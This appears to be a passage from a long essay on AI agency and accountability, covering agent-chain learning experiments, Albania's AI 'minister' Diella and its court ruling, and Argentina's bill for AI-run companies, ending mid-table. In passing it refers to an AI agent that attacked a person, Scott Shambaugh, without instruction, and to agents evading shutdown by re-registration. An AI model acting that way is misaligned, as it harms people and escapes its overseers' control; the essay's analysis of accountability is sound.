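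All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives. But when each new agent received the full record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so replacing the agent did not itself reduce learning. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. A rule that takes several lives to discover never appeared in the notes, because no writer had seen enough to work it out. On the worlds where the loss was greatest, letting each writer consult the full record recovered 70 to 82 per cent of it, though the notes stayed just as short.

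This is direct evidence that language models can build on what their predecessors left them, and that the difficulty lies in the record, not in replacing one agent with another. People may do better with short messages. In the experiment that inspired this one, chains of eight people, each with two lives in an unfamiliar video game, improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

Models in these worlds wrote notes because somebody asked them to. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on language models lived for a limited time on a grid where they had to find food. They could reproduce and create texts that outlasted them. One agent wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." The paper reports cooperative norms, attempts at government, and families of texts that built on earlier ones. This looks more promising than Canhui Liu's evolutionary experiment, where agents shared almost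 nothing, perhaps because language models were trained on text about people who leave things to posterity. But the designers had given the agents a way to make lasting texts, and another language model interpreted much of what the agents did.

Inheritance doesn't always make agents more cooperative. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a giving game for ten generations. After each generation, the better-performing half survived and advised the new agents. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not rule out that new agents' strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

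### Commitments that someone can undo

Canhui Liu's trust experiment simulates what economists call a hold-up. A joiner who builds a staircase for one house has no other buyer for it, so the owner can refuse to pay the agreed price once it is finished. If the joiner expects this, she won't start. When commitments were irreversible, agents honoured nearly all of them, and investment was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Investment fell to about 0.05 when agents could roll a commitment back, and Liu concludes that reversible agents cannot promise.

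The experiment does show that simple learners stop investing when the other side can cancel its commitment without penalty. People would do the same. For example, a customer would not pay a deposit to a builder whose contract let him cancel the job and keep the money. The result is therefore about the terms of the deal, whether people or artificial agents make it.

Promising in the ordinary sense also requires that the promiser could break her word. If an owner's bank has already locked the payment, the joiner can rely on the lock and doesn't need to trust the owner. Promises as Arendt describes them help precisely when people remain free to do something else. The simulated agents honoured commitments because doing so had benefited them in earlier rounds. The experiment didn't test whether they would keep a commitment that left them worse off, or explain themselves if they broke it.

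It also matters who can undo the commitment. The learners in the simulation could roll back their own moves, but a deployed language model usually cannot. Its user can rewind the conversation, and its operator can restore an earlier version. An operator could give up this power, for example by signing a contract to honour whatever the agent agrees to. Other people would then have good reason to invest, but they would be relying on the operator's promise.

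Resetting an agent doesn't undo what it has done to others. If an agent pays a bill and its operator then restores it from yesterday's backup, the money is still gone. MJ Rathbun's operator could erase the agent's memory of Scott Shambaugh, but Shambaugh would still remember the attack. A reset also makes the agent less accountable, because it removes the party that could have answered for what was done.

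### Deaths that an operator can reverse

An obvious objection to Liu is that programmers have built death into machines for decades. In the artificial-life programs Tierra and Avida, for example, digital organisms reproduce and die. Liu replies that somebody outside these systems decides which organisms die, and could switch death off, restore the dead from a saved state or copy them elsewhere. Nobody can do this for a human being. Liu calls this difference resettability and thinks it matters regardless of whether a machine experiences anything.

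However, the deaths in Liu's own simulations were resettable, since the programmer chose when agents died and could have restored any of them. Newcomers still learned from the record. If this counts as culture, a population can have culture without irreversible death. The agents needed a situation in which skills would disappear unless somebody recorded them. The agents on the simulated islands were in a similar position. None of them died, but they lost their working memory every hour and relied on their notes.

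Liu also argues from how people learn about death. A child learns at a grandparent's funeral what death means and how people respond to it, but the lesson affects how she lives because she will die too. A machine could learn the same lesson without being mortal itself. In a test of this idea, simulated observers watched other agents die and could then give something up to provide for a successor. Observers that would lose their skills at death did so at a rate of about 0.95, and copyable observers at about 0.05, though both had learned equally well what happens at death. Liu sees this as evidence that death motivates only those who cannot escape it, but the supposedly inescapable death was again a setting in a program. A simpler explanation for the result is that a successor needs less provision if it will receive a copy of the observer's skills anyway.

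Human death might also become resettable without changing who is an actor. If a hospital could restore accident victims from a scan taken the night before, their neighbours would still hold them to whatever they had said before the scan. But the restored person would not remember promises made after it, and the problem would get worse if people could have themselves restored to escape their debts. Here, a gap in memory that somebody can create on purpose undermines accountability. Liu concedes that no behavioural experiment can settle whether mortality is essential to people or only a fate that nobody can yet escape.

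### Inheriting and arriving

Liu uses Arendt's idea of natality to argue that a successor model "inherits rather than arrives", because it starts with what its predecessor accumulated. Human newcomers have to begin again, and Liu thinks their ignorance makes a genuine beginning possible. Adults who have to explain their customs to a child may notice that they have no good reason for some of them. A population that never has to explain its customs is less likely to reconsider them.

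The description fits copied agents and models that developers make by training older ones further. But developers also train models from random starting values, and such a model at first knows less than a newborn. It learns mostly by processing text, before anyone talks to it, whereas a child learns among people, who answer her questions and sometimes have to rethink things because of them. If ignorance matters because it leads to these exchanges, a new model misses what matters even when it inherits nothing directly from an older one.

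Children also inherit a great deal, including their language, and we still count them as newcomers. But ignorance alone doesn't lead to anything new. If an agent with an empty memory joined a naming-game population that had agreed on M, it might start with Q. It would fail and, judging by how these agents respond to failure, almost certainly switch to M. Only agents that never learned from their partners overturned conventions. The game is too simple to represent a child's questions, but it shows that newcomers can be ignorant and still only conform.

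Death and ignorance may therefore be circumstances in which human beings happen to begin things, rather than requirements for beginning. Arendt's examples of action mostly involve adults who knew their world well, and she writes that people, though they must die, are born in order to begin. Villagers who stopped ageing could still propose a shared oven, promise to help build it and forgive whoever let the fire go out.

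Mortality has one role in her account that is harder to replace. A person's life story reveals "who" they are, and an immortal's story would never be complete. But this role concerns how others come to know an actor, and it requires some kind of ending, which machines can have. MJ Rathbun's public activity ended within weeks, and anyone can now read its story from start to finish.

Liu's concern about copying is stronger if it rests on Arendt's requirement that actors differ from one another. In the ageless village, the same people would still be arguing about the oven after three hundred years, but a child might suggest something none of them had considered. A thousand copies of one villager would add voices but no new point of view, even if every copy died at the end of the day.

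## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new government. It was to take charge of public procurement, through which the state buys roads, medicines and other things from private firms, usually by competitive bidding. Unlike the republic that agents proclaimed on Moltbook, which bound nobody, a minister makes decisions that bind other people. Diella is therefore a good case for asking what holding office involves besides producing decisions, as long as we separate what the government announced from what the system does.

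### From help desk to cabinet

Albanians already knew Diella, whose name means "sun". According to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), it had worked since January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people get official documents. Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reports that the state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha.

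Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* notes that the government did not explain how people would supervise the system or keep it from being manipulated. Some Albanians predicted on social media that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania.

On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which appointed Rama prime minister, and on 15 September he signed decree 333, which appointed the cabinet. Both decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence called Diella, but neither separately appointed Diella. Journalists gave it different titles. Kosovo 2.0 called it the minister of public procurement, while Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026) called it the minister of state for digital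 intelligence.

Diella then addressed parliament and defended itself against people who thought it unfit for office because it wasn't human. The speech was a recording, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

### The first year

A year later, ABC Color reports, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, had found Diella's role in tenders unclear, and the head of the procurement authority said that the system was still in development. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a video message, released by the government in November 2026, in which Diella presented a plan for centralised purchasing. The message treated procurement as a task still ahead. There is thus no good evidence that Diella has awarded any contracts.

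Meanwhile, AKSHI came under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. Pérez found no sign that anyone had misused Diella's platform, and 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises work by a network of investigative reporters, adds that the contracts for developing Diella are not among the suspect ones. The affair shows that the people who build and maintain such a system can be corrupt, though not that the system itself is. Experts quoted in *OCCRP* say that the system's value depends on who controls the data.

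Rama's own description has also changed. In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he called Diella an "instrument" his government had created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

### The Constitutional Court's answer

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella in the two decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also said that Diella did not meet the constitutional criteria for a minister.

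The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains the two main grounds. The passages concern one person, the prime minister, and lay down no general rule, so the Court could not review them in the abstract. The deputies also had no standing to complain about a conflict between state bodies, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

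*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes at length the Court's description of Diella, given in its answer to the point about criteria. According to this report, the Court described the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity or the ability to act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It isn't a ministry either, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The opposition, which had complained that a machine could not be a minister, lost partly because the Court agreed that Diella was not one.

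Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They thought presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rule, without discussing Diella's status.

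The Court also said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for what is done with the tool, and may not use the technology as an excuse. An Albanian official could not escape responsibility by pointing out, as MJ Rathbun's operator did of the agent's attack, that nobody had ordered it. Rama is responsible for setting up and running Diella, and whichever official has the legal power to award a contract would be responsible for that contract. But ABC Color reports that no law names anyone as answerable for the system's decisions, so a firm that lost a tender might have trouble finding the right official.

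Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) concludes that Diella's appointment remains in force. After the ruling, the appointment allows Rama to keep running the system and calling it a minister, but little more.

### What an office-holder does

Suppose a minister awards the repair of a mountain road to a firm that was not the lowest bidder. When a deputy asks why, she says the road is the only way to a hospital, so speed mattered more than price. The deputy replies that the same firm missed its last two deadlines. The minister may know something that answers this, or she may decide she was wrong and reopen the tender. If she does neither, parliament can press for her removal, and she would lose her post and some of her reputation. She can also resign rather than sign a contract she thinks is corrupt.

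A recorded speech does none of this, since deputies can't question it. The government could easily connect a language model to the chamber, and it would probably answer fluently. But it would be doing the minister's job only if the reasons it gave were the ones that had decided the tender, and if a good objection could change the award. A model that explained scores produced by another program would be doing a job closer to a press officer's.

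A minister's dismissal is harder to imitate with an AI. Rama could switch Diella off at any time, but he would be the one embarrassed. Diella also could not resign in protest at his instructions, so putting it in charge of tenders would remove one person who might have refused him.

The actress has suffered most from the public's reaction to the minister. Bisha says that strangers harass her online, call her Diella in the street and believe she is in the government. Her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and ran out at the end of 2025. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she is suing for a million euros and that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed her case to proceed. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd and welcomed the chance to settle it in court.

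According to Ohly, when an artificial system speaks in a real person's voice, that person isn't speaking and the system doesn't mean what it says, so listeners can't tell whom to hold accountable for the words. In Diella's case, some listeners held Bisha accountable.

### Herzog's argument

This matters mainly if an official's job involves more than choosing the right firm. The political philosopher Lisa Herzog (2021) argues in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* that decisions can also be valuable because people make them together. In what she calls "Arendtian practices", people meet as equals, exchange views and form a shared judgment, and may start something new. Arendt looked for such encounters mainly in politics, but Herzog also finds them among colleagues, neighbours and parents at a school. In her example, a few strangers in a bookshop start talking about a bestseller, recommend other novels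 to one another and end up founding a book club.

Herzog contrasts these practices with algorithmic decisions in three respects, beginning with plurality. An online shop also recommends books, but it treats the customer as a collection of data points, such as her age and past purchases, and compares her with customers who have similar data. More data would make the categories finer, but they would still describe only "what" she is and not "who" she is. She usually can't see which criteria the system uses, or demand an explanation from it in a frank conversation.

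Natality is missing because an algorithm relies on patterns in past data continuing. Herzog accepts that it can find new means, but not that it can find new ends. A recipe program may combine flavours that no cook has tried, but it won't detect that the guests don't want experimental food and that the host should order pizza and talk to them about their relationship problems. Her policy example is the shift from seeing drug addiction as purely medical to considering addicts' social circumstances, which took political struggle.

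The last contrast concerns judgment, which for Arendt means assessing a particular case while imagining how it looks to others. People who judge together try to persuade one another openly. Herzog says that trying to persuade an algorithm makes no sense, and that anyone who wants a different result has to guess which inputs will produce it.

Some of this is out of date. When she wrote, the impressive systems were each confined to one domain. A current language model can discuss recipes, relationships and road repairs in the same conversation, and may change its answer when given a good argument. The agent that chose to study ant colonies also found a modest goal without anyone suggesting it.

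Herzog's main argument doesn't depend on these limits, so it would apply even to a perfectly fair and accurate algorithm. In one of her cases, a team of public employees meets every day to share out tasks and discuss clients, until a program takes over the allocation. Suppose the program assigns every case exactly as the meeting would have. The clients are no worse off that day, but the employees have lost a chance for someone to say that the team is pursuing the wrong goal. They also get less practice in settling common affairs with equals, which Herzog thinks a democracy depends on. She expects the losses to fall on the middle and lower ranks and on people who rely on public services, because executives are unlikely to automate their own meetings.

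She says that other considerations can outweigh these reasons, and that an emergency may call for speed instead of discussion. She also doesn't want meetings about everything. Algorithms suit repetitive tasks in a single domain where people agree on the goal and can tell success from failure. They can also help people detect their own biases, and people might use the time saved to make decisions together.

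### Applying her criteria to a tender

Procurement contains both kinds of task. Take the mountain road again, and suppose that two firms bid for the repair. A common way to score bids is

score = *w*ₚ × (lowest price / bid's price) + *w*ₜ × (shortest time / bid's time)

where *w*ₚ and *w*ₜ are the points available for price and speed.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €900,000 | €1,000,000 |
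| Time needed | 12 months | 8 months |
| Score with 80 points for price, 20 for speed | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Score with 60 points for price, 40 for speed | 86.7 | 94.0 |

Once the points are fixed, a machine can calculate the scores, and it should not be open to persuasion, because a bidder who talked it into a better score would be cheating the others. But the choice between 80 and 60 points for price determines who wins, and it depends on how much four months without a proper road to the hospital matter, which cannot be calculated. Patients, taxpayers and drivers will give different answers, and someone may ask whether a clinic in the village would be better than a road. By Herzog's criteria, people should discuss this choice. Rama did not distinguish between setting the points and calculating the scores when he announced that Diella would manage and award all tenders.

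### Rule by nobody

Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", a form of government in which no one can be asked to explain a decision. Each official applies rules that someone else made, and a citizen who objects can go from office to office without finding anybody responsible. In her 1969 essay "Reflections on Violence", she considers this potentially the most tyrannical form of rule, because under a tyrant there is still somebody to accuse. Herzog thinks an algorithm takes this further, since a citizen can at least try to sway a rule-bound clerk.

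If Diella awarded tenders as announced, the description would fit it well. Ohly also warns that if an authority uses the same language model to reject applications and then to answer the appeals, the citizen never reaches a person and the bureaucracy becomes a closed system.

The Constitutional Court's principle is the obvious remedy because it always makes some official responsible, but it works only if that official has the time, information and authority to decide differently from the system. An official who approves two hundred recommendations a day and can't explain any of them is responsible only in a formal sense. Herzog points to research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve, which makes such approvals likely.

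### Ohly on political space

Ohly claims that machines cannot act and, separately, that they should not occupy the space in which people do. His main example is a state that abolishes elections because an AI predicts what citizens want better than they know it themselves. Ohly writes that such a government carries out an instruction manual. Its only claim to authority would be its record of correct predictions, which it would certify itself. If citizens disagreed with a prediction, the prediction would prevail only if the state enforced it against them.

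In his view, political freedom consists partly in giving one another temporary roles and accepting the risk of regretting it. Even a perfect forecast that a voter will be disappointed in eight months would not justify taking away her right to choose today.

Ohly concludes that AI "cannot act and therefore should not occupy the human sphere of action". The second claim does not follow from the first, since a voting machine cannot act either, and it does no harm in a parliament. The AI in his example is objectionable because it takes over a choice that belongs to the citizens. That would be just as objectionable if the AI could act, or if a very perceptive human adviser did it. The second claim is therefore stronger than Ohly makes it, because it holds even if he is wrong about the first.

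It also doesn't exclude every use of programs in government. Ohly distinguishes between paying out tax money, which is administration, and deciding how to distribute it, which is a matter for parliamentary debate. Scoring bids is administrative, but holding a cabinet seat is not. Ohly also warns that people endanger their own freedom to act when they start to regard programs as capable of action, so the title matters even if Diella has no function.

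### A country of cousins

Rama's best argument for Diella is that the alternative is officials who may favour their friends and relatives, rather than equals weighing one another's views. In an interview quoted by Ta Nea, he said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, and that fair dealing is difficult in "a country of cousins". A firm that loses a contract to the minister's cousin hasn't been treated as an equal, and the minister won't give parliament her real reasons. An honest bidder would rightly prefer a program that applies published rules to everyone.

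Herzog partly concedes this, saying one must ask whether officials with discretion would use it properly or for private gain. She argues that the best alternative to an algorithm is often a diverse group deliberating face to face, since a lone official brings individual biases. A group would be harder to bribe, though in a small country its members may also be relatives. Rama has the stronger argument when it comes to scoring bids.

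But his argument supports Diella as an instrument. He praises the system for lacking friends, appetites and fear. A set of scales also lacks them, which is why traders and customers trust it. An actor has loyalties, debts and a reputation among other people, and people exchange favours through these ties. Acquiring them would make Diella a stronger candidate for an actor but less able to guard against corruption. The argument does not require it to be a minister, address parliament or have a face.

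The argument has a gap even if it only defends the program as an instrument. A corrupt official who can no longer alter the scores can still set the scoring rules so that a particular firm will win, and the program will award it the contract by applying those rules impartially. The staff who maintain the program can still fear reprisals, and the investigation of AKSHI concerns people in that position. Published criteria, records that losing bidders can inspect and an official who has to defend the award would close much of the gap, whether or not anyone called the program a minister.

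## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Albania gave Diella a title but no legal capacity. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a type of company that AI systems would run day to day. The company would have legal personality, so it could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, called it the "non-human corporation" in a *Financial Times* article on 3 June 2026. According to Daily Maverick's summary of the article, AI agents or robots would own and operate such a company, and human shareholders would be optional. The bill, however, treats owning a company differently from operating one.

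### What the bill permits

The government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would replace a companies law from 1972, and most of it does not concern AI. The central provision on AI is article 14 of the executive's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). Under it, a company of any type counts as "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its systems harm someone, it is liable with its own assets. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same wording from the version that reached the Senate.

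The article doesn't make an AI agent a person or an owner. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business and share its profits and losses. Article 10 requires the statutes to identify these partners, who can be human beings or legal persons such as other companies. A program is neither, so it can't be a partner. Because one company may own another, there could be several companies between the business and its human owner. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* also explains that the company, not a program like ChatGPT, would hold the rights and duties.

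The bill is less clear about whether the company needs a human administrator. Under Article 14, the company needs no staff for ordinary operation, but the article doesn't mention directors. The general articles require a company to organise its administration and publish the administrators' names, but they don't specify that administrators must be human. According to iProfesional, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the Senate version as allowing AI agents to fill the board.

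The bill also introduces decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run wholly or partly on rules written in code and usually recorded on a blockchain. People often confuse DAOs with automated companies, but a DAO need not use AI. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports, based on legal analyses of the draft, that a DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations when it is founded. Both automated companies and DAOs would need a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

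### Who would have to pay

Article 14 makes the company liable, but other articles of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft sometimes extend liability to the people behind it.

| Who pays | In what circumstances | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its AI systems cause damage | 14 |
| Partners | Normally only up to the contribution they promised | 18 |
| Partners, or others who control the company | Somebody uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without provable intent to defraud | 3 |
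| Partners and administrators | The company's purpose is criminal, or crime is its main continuing activity; in the second case, partners who prove good faith are exempt | 16, 17 |
| A person who fronts for a hidden partner | Without limit, if the company cannot pay | 20, 21 |

elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes an example of an automated company from an official close to Sturzenegger. Someone writes an algorithm that produces news articles, and a newspaper hires it as a company. Suppose it falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud, and a court awards her 50 million pesos. Partners may set the company's capital at whatever figure they like, and if the company owns only 2 million pesos, she will normally get no more than that. To collect the rest from the partners, she would have to persuade a court that somebody had abused the company's legal personality.

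A badly funded company with a human newsroom could leave her no better off, but she could also sue the reporter or the editor. In an automated company, the nearest equivalent is whoever set up or supervised the software. Legal commentary cited by The Next Web holds that a director who sets up or supervises the system remains answerable for what it does. That helps her only if the company has such a director and she can prove what the director did.

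### Public descriptions and the text

Milei's claim that AI agents could own companies therefore goes further than the draft, as does elDiarioAR's phrase for the new company, "a robot with legal personality". The official's example also goes too far. He describes the company as a robot with no people, yet says that somebody developed the algorithm, and article 1 still requires someone to found the company and contribute something to it. El Cronista notes that current Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons represented by humans. The draft still requires a person as owner but relaxes what humans have to do once the company is founded.

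The official also named Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands as precedents. The Wyoming and Vermont laws mainly concern companies organised through blockchains, and are precedents for letting code manage a company but not for letting an AI agent own one.

### In the Senate

Sturzenegger defended the bill before senators on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Muñoz mentions doubts about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived it in committee (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Specialists who appeared there disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma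 de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

That month, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that her party wanted to amend the bill to require automated companies to have humans responsible for them. A competing bill in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the senate of Corrientes province raised a different concern, about the powers of the provinces.

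The Senate was still debating the government's bill after Bullrich's announcement, according to iProfesional. It held its last ordinary session of the year in late November. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) and Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* report votes on elections, gambling, rural vandalism and school bullying, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the companies bill had not passed. The ordinary period ended on 30 November, and the executive sets the agenda for any extraordinary session after that.

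### Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times*. According to Daily Maverick, he argued that legal personality would give an AI agent a master key to the financial, economic and political systems and leave no human to hold accountable. The threat of prison, which deters executives, has no effect on a machine. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that agents should have no more rights than a laptop.

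Milei replied that legal personality would make agents easier to govern. Authorities could monitor and fine them, seize their assets, withdraw their licences, disable them or dissolve them. The government makes a related argument for recognising DAOs in the bill's rationale, quoted in La Nación's *Ley de sociedades* (2026), which warns that new forms of organisation without legal recognition may operate with no one clearly responsible. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley dislikes Milei's deregulation but accepts the argument about accountability. He writes in Daily Maverick that if an unnamed agent empties a bank account, there is nobody to summon or fine, and that legal personality would provide a way to restrain such agents.

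The bill would give authorities control only over agents whose owners register them, and a thief has every reason not to. An agent can also be traceable without legal personality. Cars have number plates, and maritime law in many countries lets a creditor have a ship arrested as security for a claim. Authorities can already order whoever runs a program to switch it off. The company adds two useful things, a fixed address for lawsuits and a separate fund from which victims can claim, though the fund may be almost empty.

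Fines also lose their force when the company has little to lose. Suppose a company can earn a million pesos by breaking a rule and pay it out to its owners at once. The chance of getting caught is one in two, and the fine is 10 million. Its expected loss is

0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5,000,000 pesos

so even a purely calculating company would obey. But if only 200,000 pesos remain in the company, it can't lose more than that, and its expected loss falls to 100,000. Breaking the rule now pays. An executive who might go to prison would still have a reason to obey, as Harari says. An AI agent that weighs fines against profits would not. Requiring automated companies to carry insurance or a minimum amount of capital would restore some of the deterrent.

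Harari's argument is strongest against a company with no human owner, which Milei described but the draft does not create. Under the draft, human partners can still lose their contributions. Harari's historical example, the Dutch East India Company, gives his argument only limited support because people ran the company throughout. Milei had praised it for inventing limited liability in 1602. The Next Web reports Harari's reply that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial port that the company built at Jayakarta. The example shows how dangerous a company can be when it has an army and faces no effective authority, whether or not humans are in charge.

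Dissolving a company may not stop its software either. An owner could start another company and run the same agent under a new name, as MJ Rathbun's operator could have done on GitHub. A human executive who is banned from running companies stays banned after changing employers. Authorities could try to ban an AI agent in the same way, but they would have to decide how much of its model, instructions and memory must change before it counts as a different agent.

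### How a company can be an agent

Ordinary companies are the best precedent for an artificial actor. People make agreements with them, complain to them and blame them, even though they are not human beings. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that blaming a company is sometimes more than shorthand for blaming the people inside it.

On their account, a group must meet the same conditions as any other agent, even one as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner. It must represent how things are, have preferences about how they should be, and be able to act on both. It must also be reasonably rational, so that its judgments respond to evidence, don't contradict one another and guide what it does. A crowd waiting for a bus doesn't meet these conditions, but a company with a board, records and procedures can.

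The requirement of consistency can separate the group's judgment from those of its members. Imagine a furniture company with three directors who must decide whether to recall a chair. They agree on the rule that they should recall it if, and only if, the joint is weak and a break could injure someone:

recall ⇔ (weak joint ∧ risk of injury)

They then vote on each point.

| | Is the joint weak? | Could a break injure someone? | Recall the chair? |
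|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's judgments are consistent, the majority's are not. The board finds, by two votes to one on each question, that the joint is weak and that a break could injure someone. Its own rule then calls for a recall, but it rejects the recall, also by two votes to one. List and Pettit had already shown, in a theorem published in 2002, that changing the required majority would not remove the problem in general. When questions depend on one another in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent judgments the members may hold, count all members equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always reach a complete and consistent set of answers.

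The board can avoid this problem by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows. The company then recalls the chair, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. This judgment still depends entirely on what the directors think, and no additional mind is involved. But a customer who wants to know why the company recalled the chair has to ask for the company's reasons, because asking each director whether he favoured a recall won't tell her.

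List and Pettit add that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge what is at stake, and controls which option it takes. The furniture company plausibly meets all three conditions. The directors can put the risk of injury on the agenda, and their decision determines whether the chairs stay in shops. The company's responsibility doesn't cancel the directors' own. The second director, for instance, may have ignored a report about injuries.

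### List's comparison with AI

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems. Both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect the social world, and both can cause harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, could under certain conditions be responsible agents and have limited rights and legal personality. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else takes on the liability. A stronger moral status would require consciousness, a prospect he considers very hypothetical.

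The comparison with companies answers the objection that AI systems cannot be agents because they are made by people and lack bodies, since the same reasoning would rule out companies as agents. But List also notes that companies have human members, while AI systems run on electronic hardware. This difference affects their place in a shared social world more than their ability to pursue goals.

A company with an AI board could meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. If three AI directors voted as the human ones did, the same problem would arise and the same procedure would solve it. However, the directors might all be copies of one model with the same information. They would then tend to make the same judgments, so a unanimous vote would express only one opinion. If a single model runs the whole company, its judgments are the company's, and a theory of group agency adds little.

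Responsibility is harder to establish. The researchers in Buenos Aires warn, according to iProfesional, that nobody can guarantee that current AI systems will follow given goals or rules in every situation. That alone doesn't rule out control, since people aren't perfectly reliable either, but it makes it risky to assume that a company controls its conduct because a rule appears in an agent's instructions. Someone would also have to show that the reasons the agents gave for a decision actually produced it.

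People in an ordinary company do more than make its decisions. An engineer can refuse to sign off on the chair, and an employee can tell a newspaper about the injuries. A director has to face customers' questions and may have to explain to her neighbours what the company did. When a court fines the company, people there lose bonuses or jobs. These people make the company responsive to outsiders even when its procedures are poor. Software could do some of this work, such as reporting a dangerous product, but without the same personal risk.

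Many holding companies already own shares and employ nobody, and courts readily treat them as legal persons. A company without people can therefore be a legal person and, if its software is good enough, an agent. It fits much less well with the part of the precedent that makes companies actors, which is that people inside them answer to people outside. Holding companies are a discouraging precedent for this kind of accountability, because people sometimes use them to conceal who owns what.

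Bullrich's amendment would put a human back in this position. This would help only if the person had the information and power to overrule the system, as with an official who approves a program's recommendations. The Buenos Aires researchers add that humans too far removed from the consequences may have an incentive to supervise less.

### Recognising an act without an actor

According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal problem with automated companies is how to attribute and prove will and responsibility when a business has no human operators. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's legal informatics centre CodeX, address the same problem for AI agents in general. Their white paper, which Mondaq summarises, separates three things that debates about AI personhood tend to merge: status (whether something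 is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility), and governance (liability rules, regulation and insurance in practice).

Courts have always attributed intent without seeing into anyone's mind. They infer it from what people do, hold parties to the ordinary meaning of their words, and attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to a developer, deployer or user, without the system itself needing legal status. They propose five factors for deciding when to do this, which can be applied to the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

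| Factor | What a court would consider | The attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
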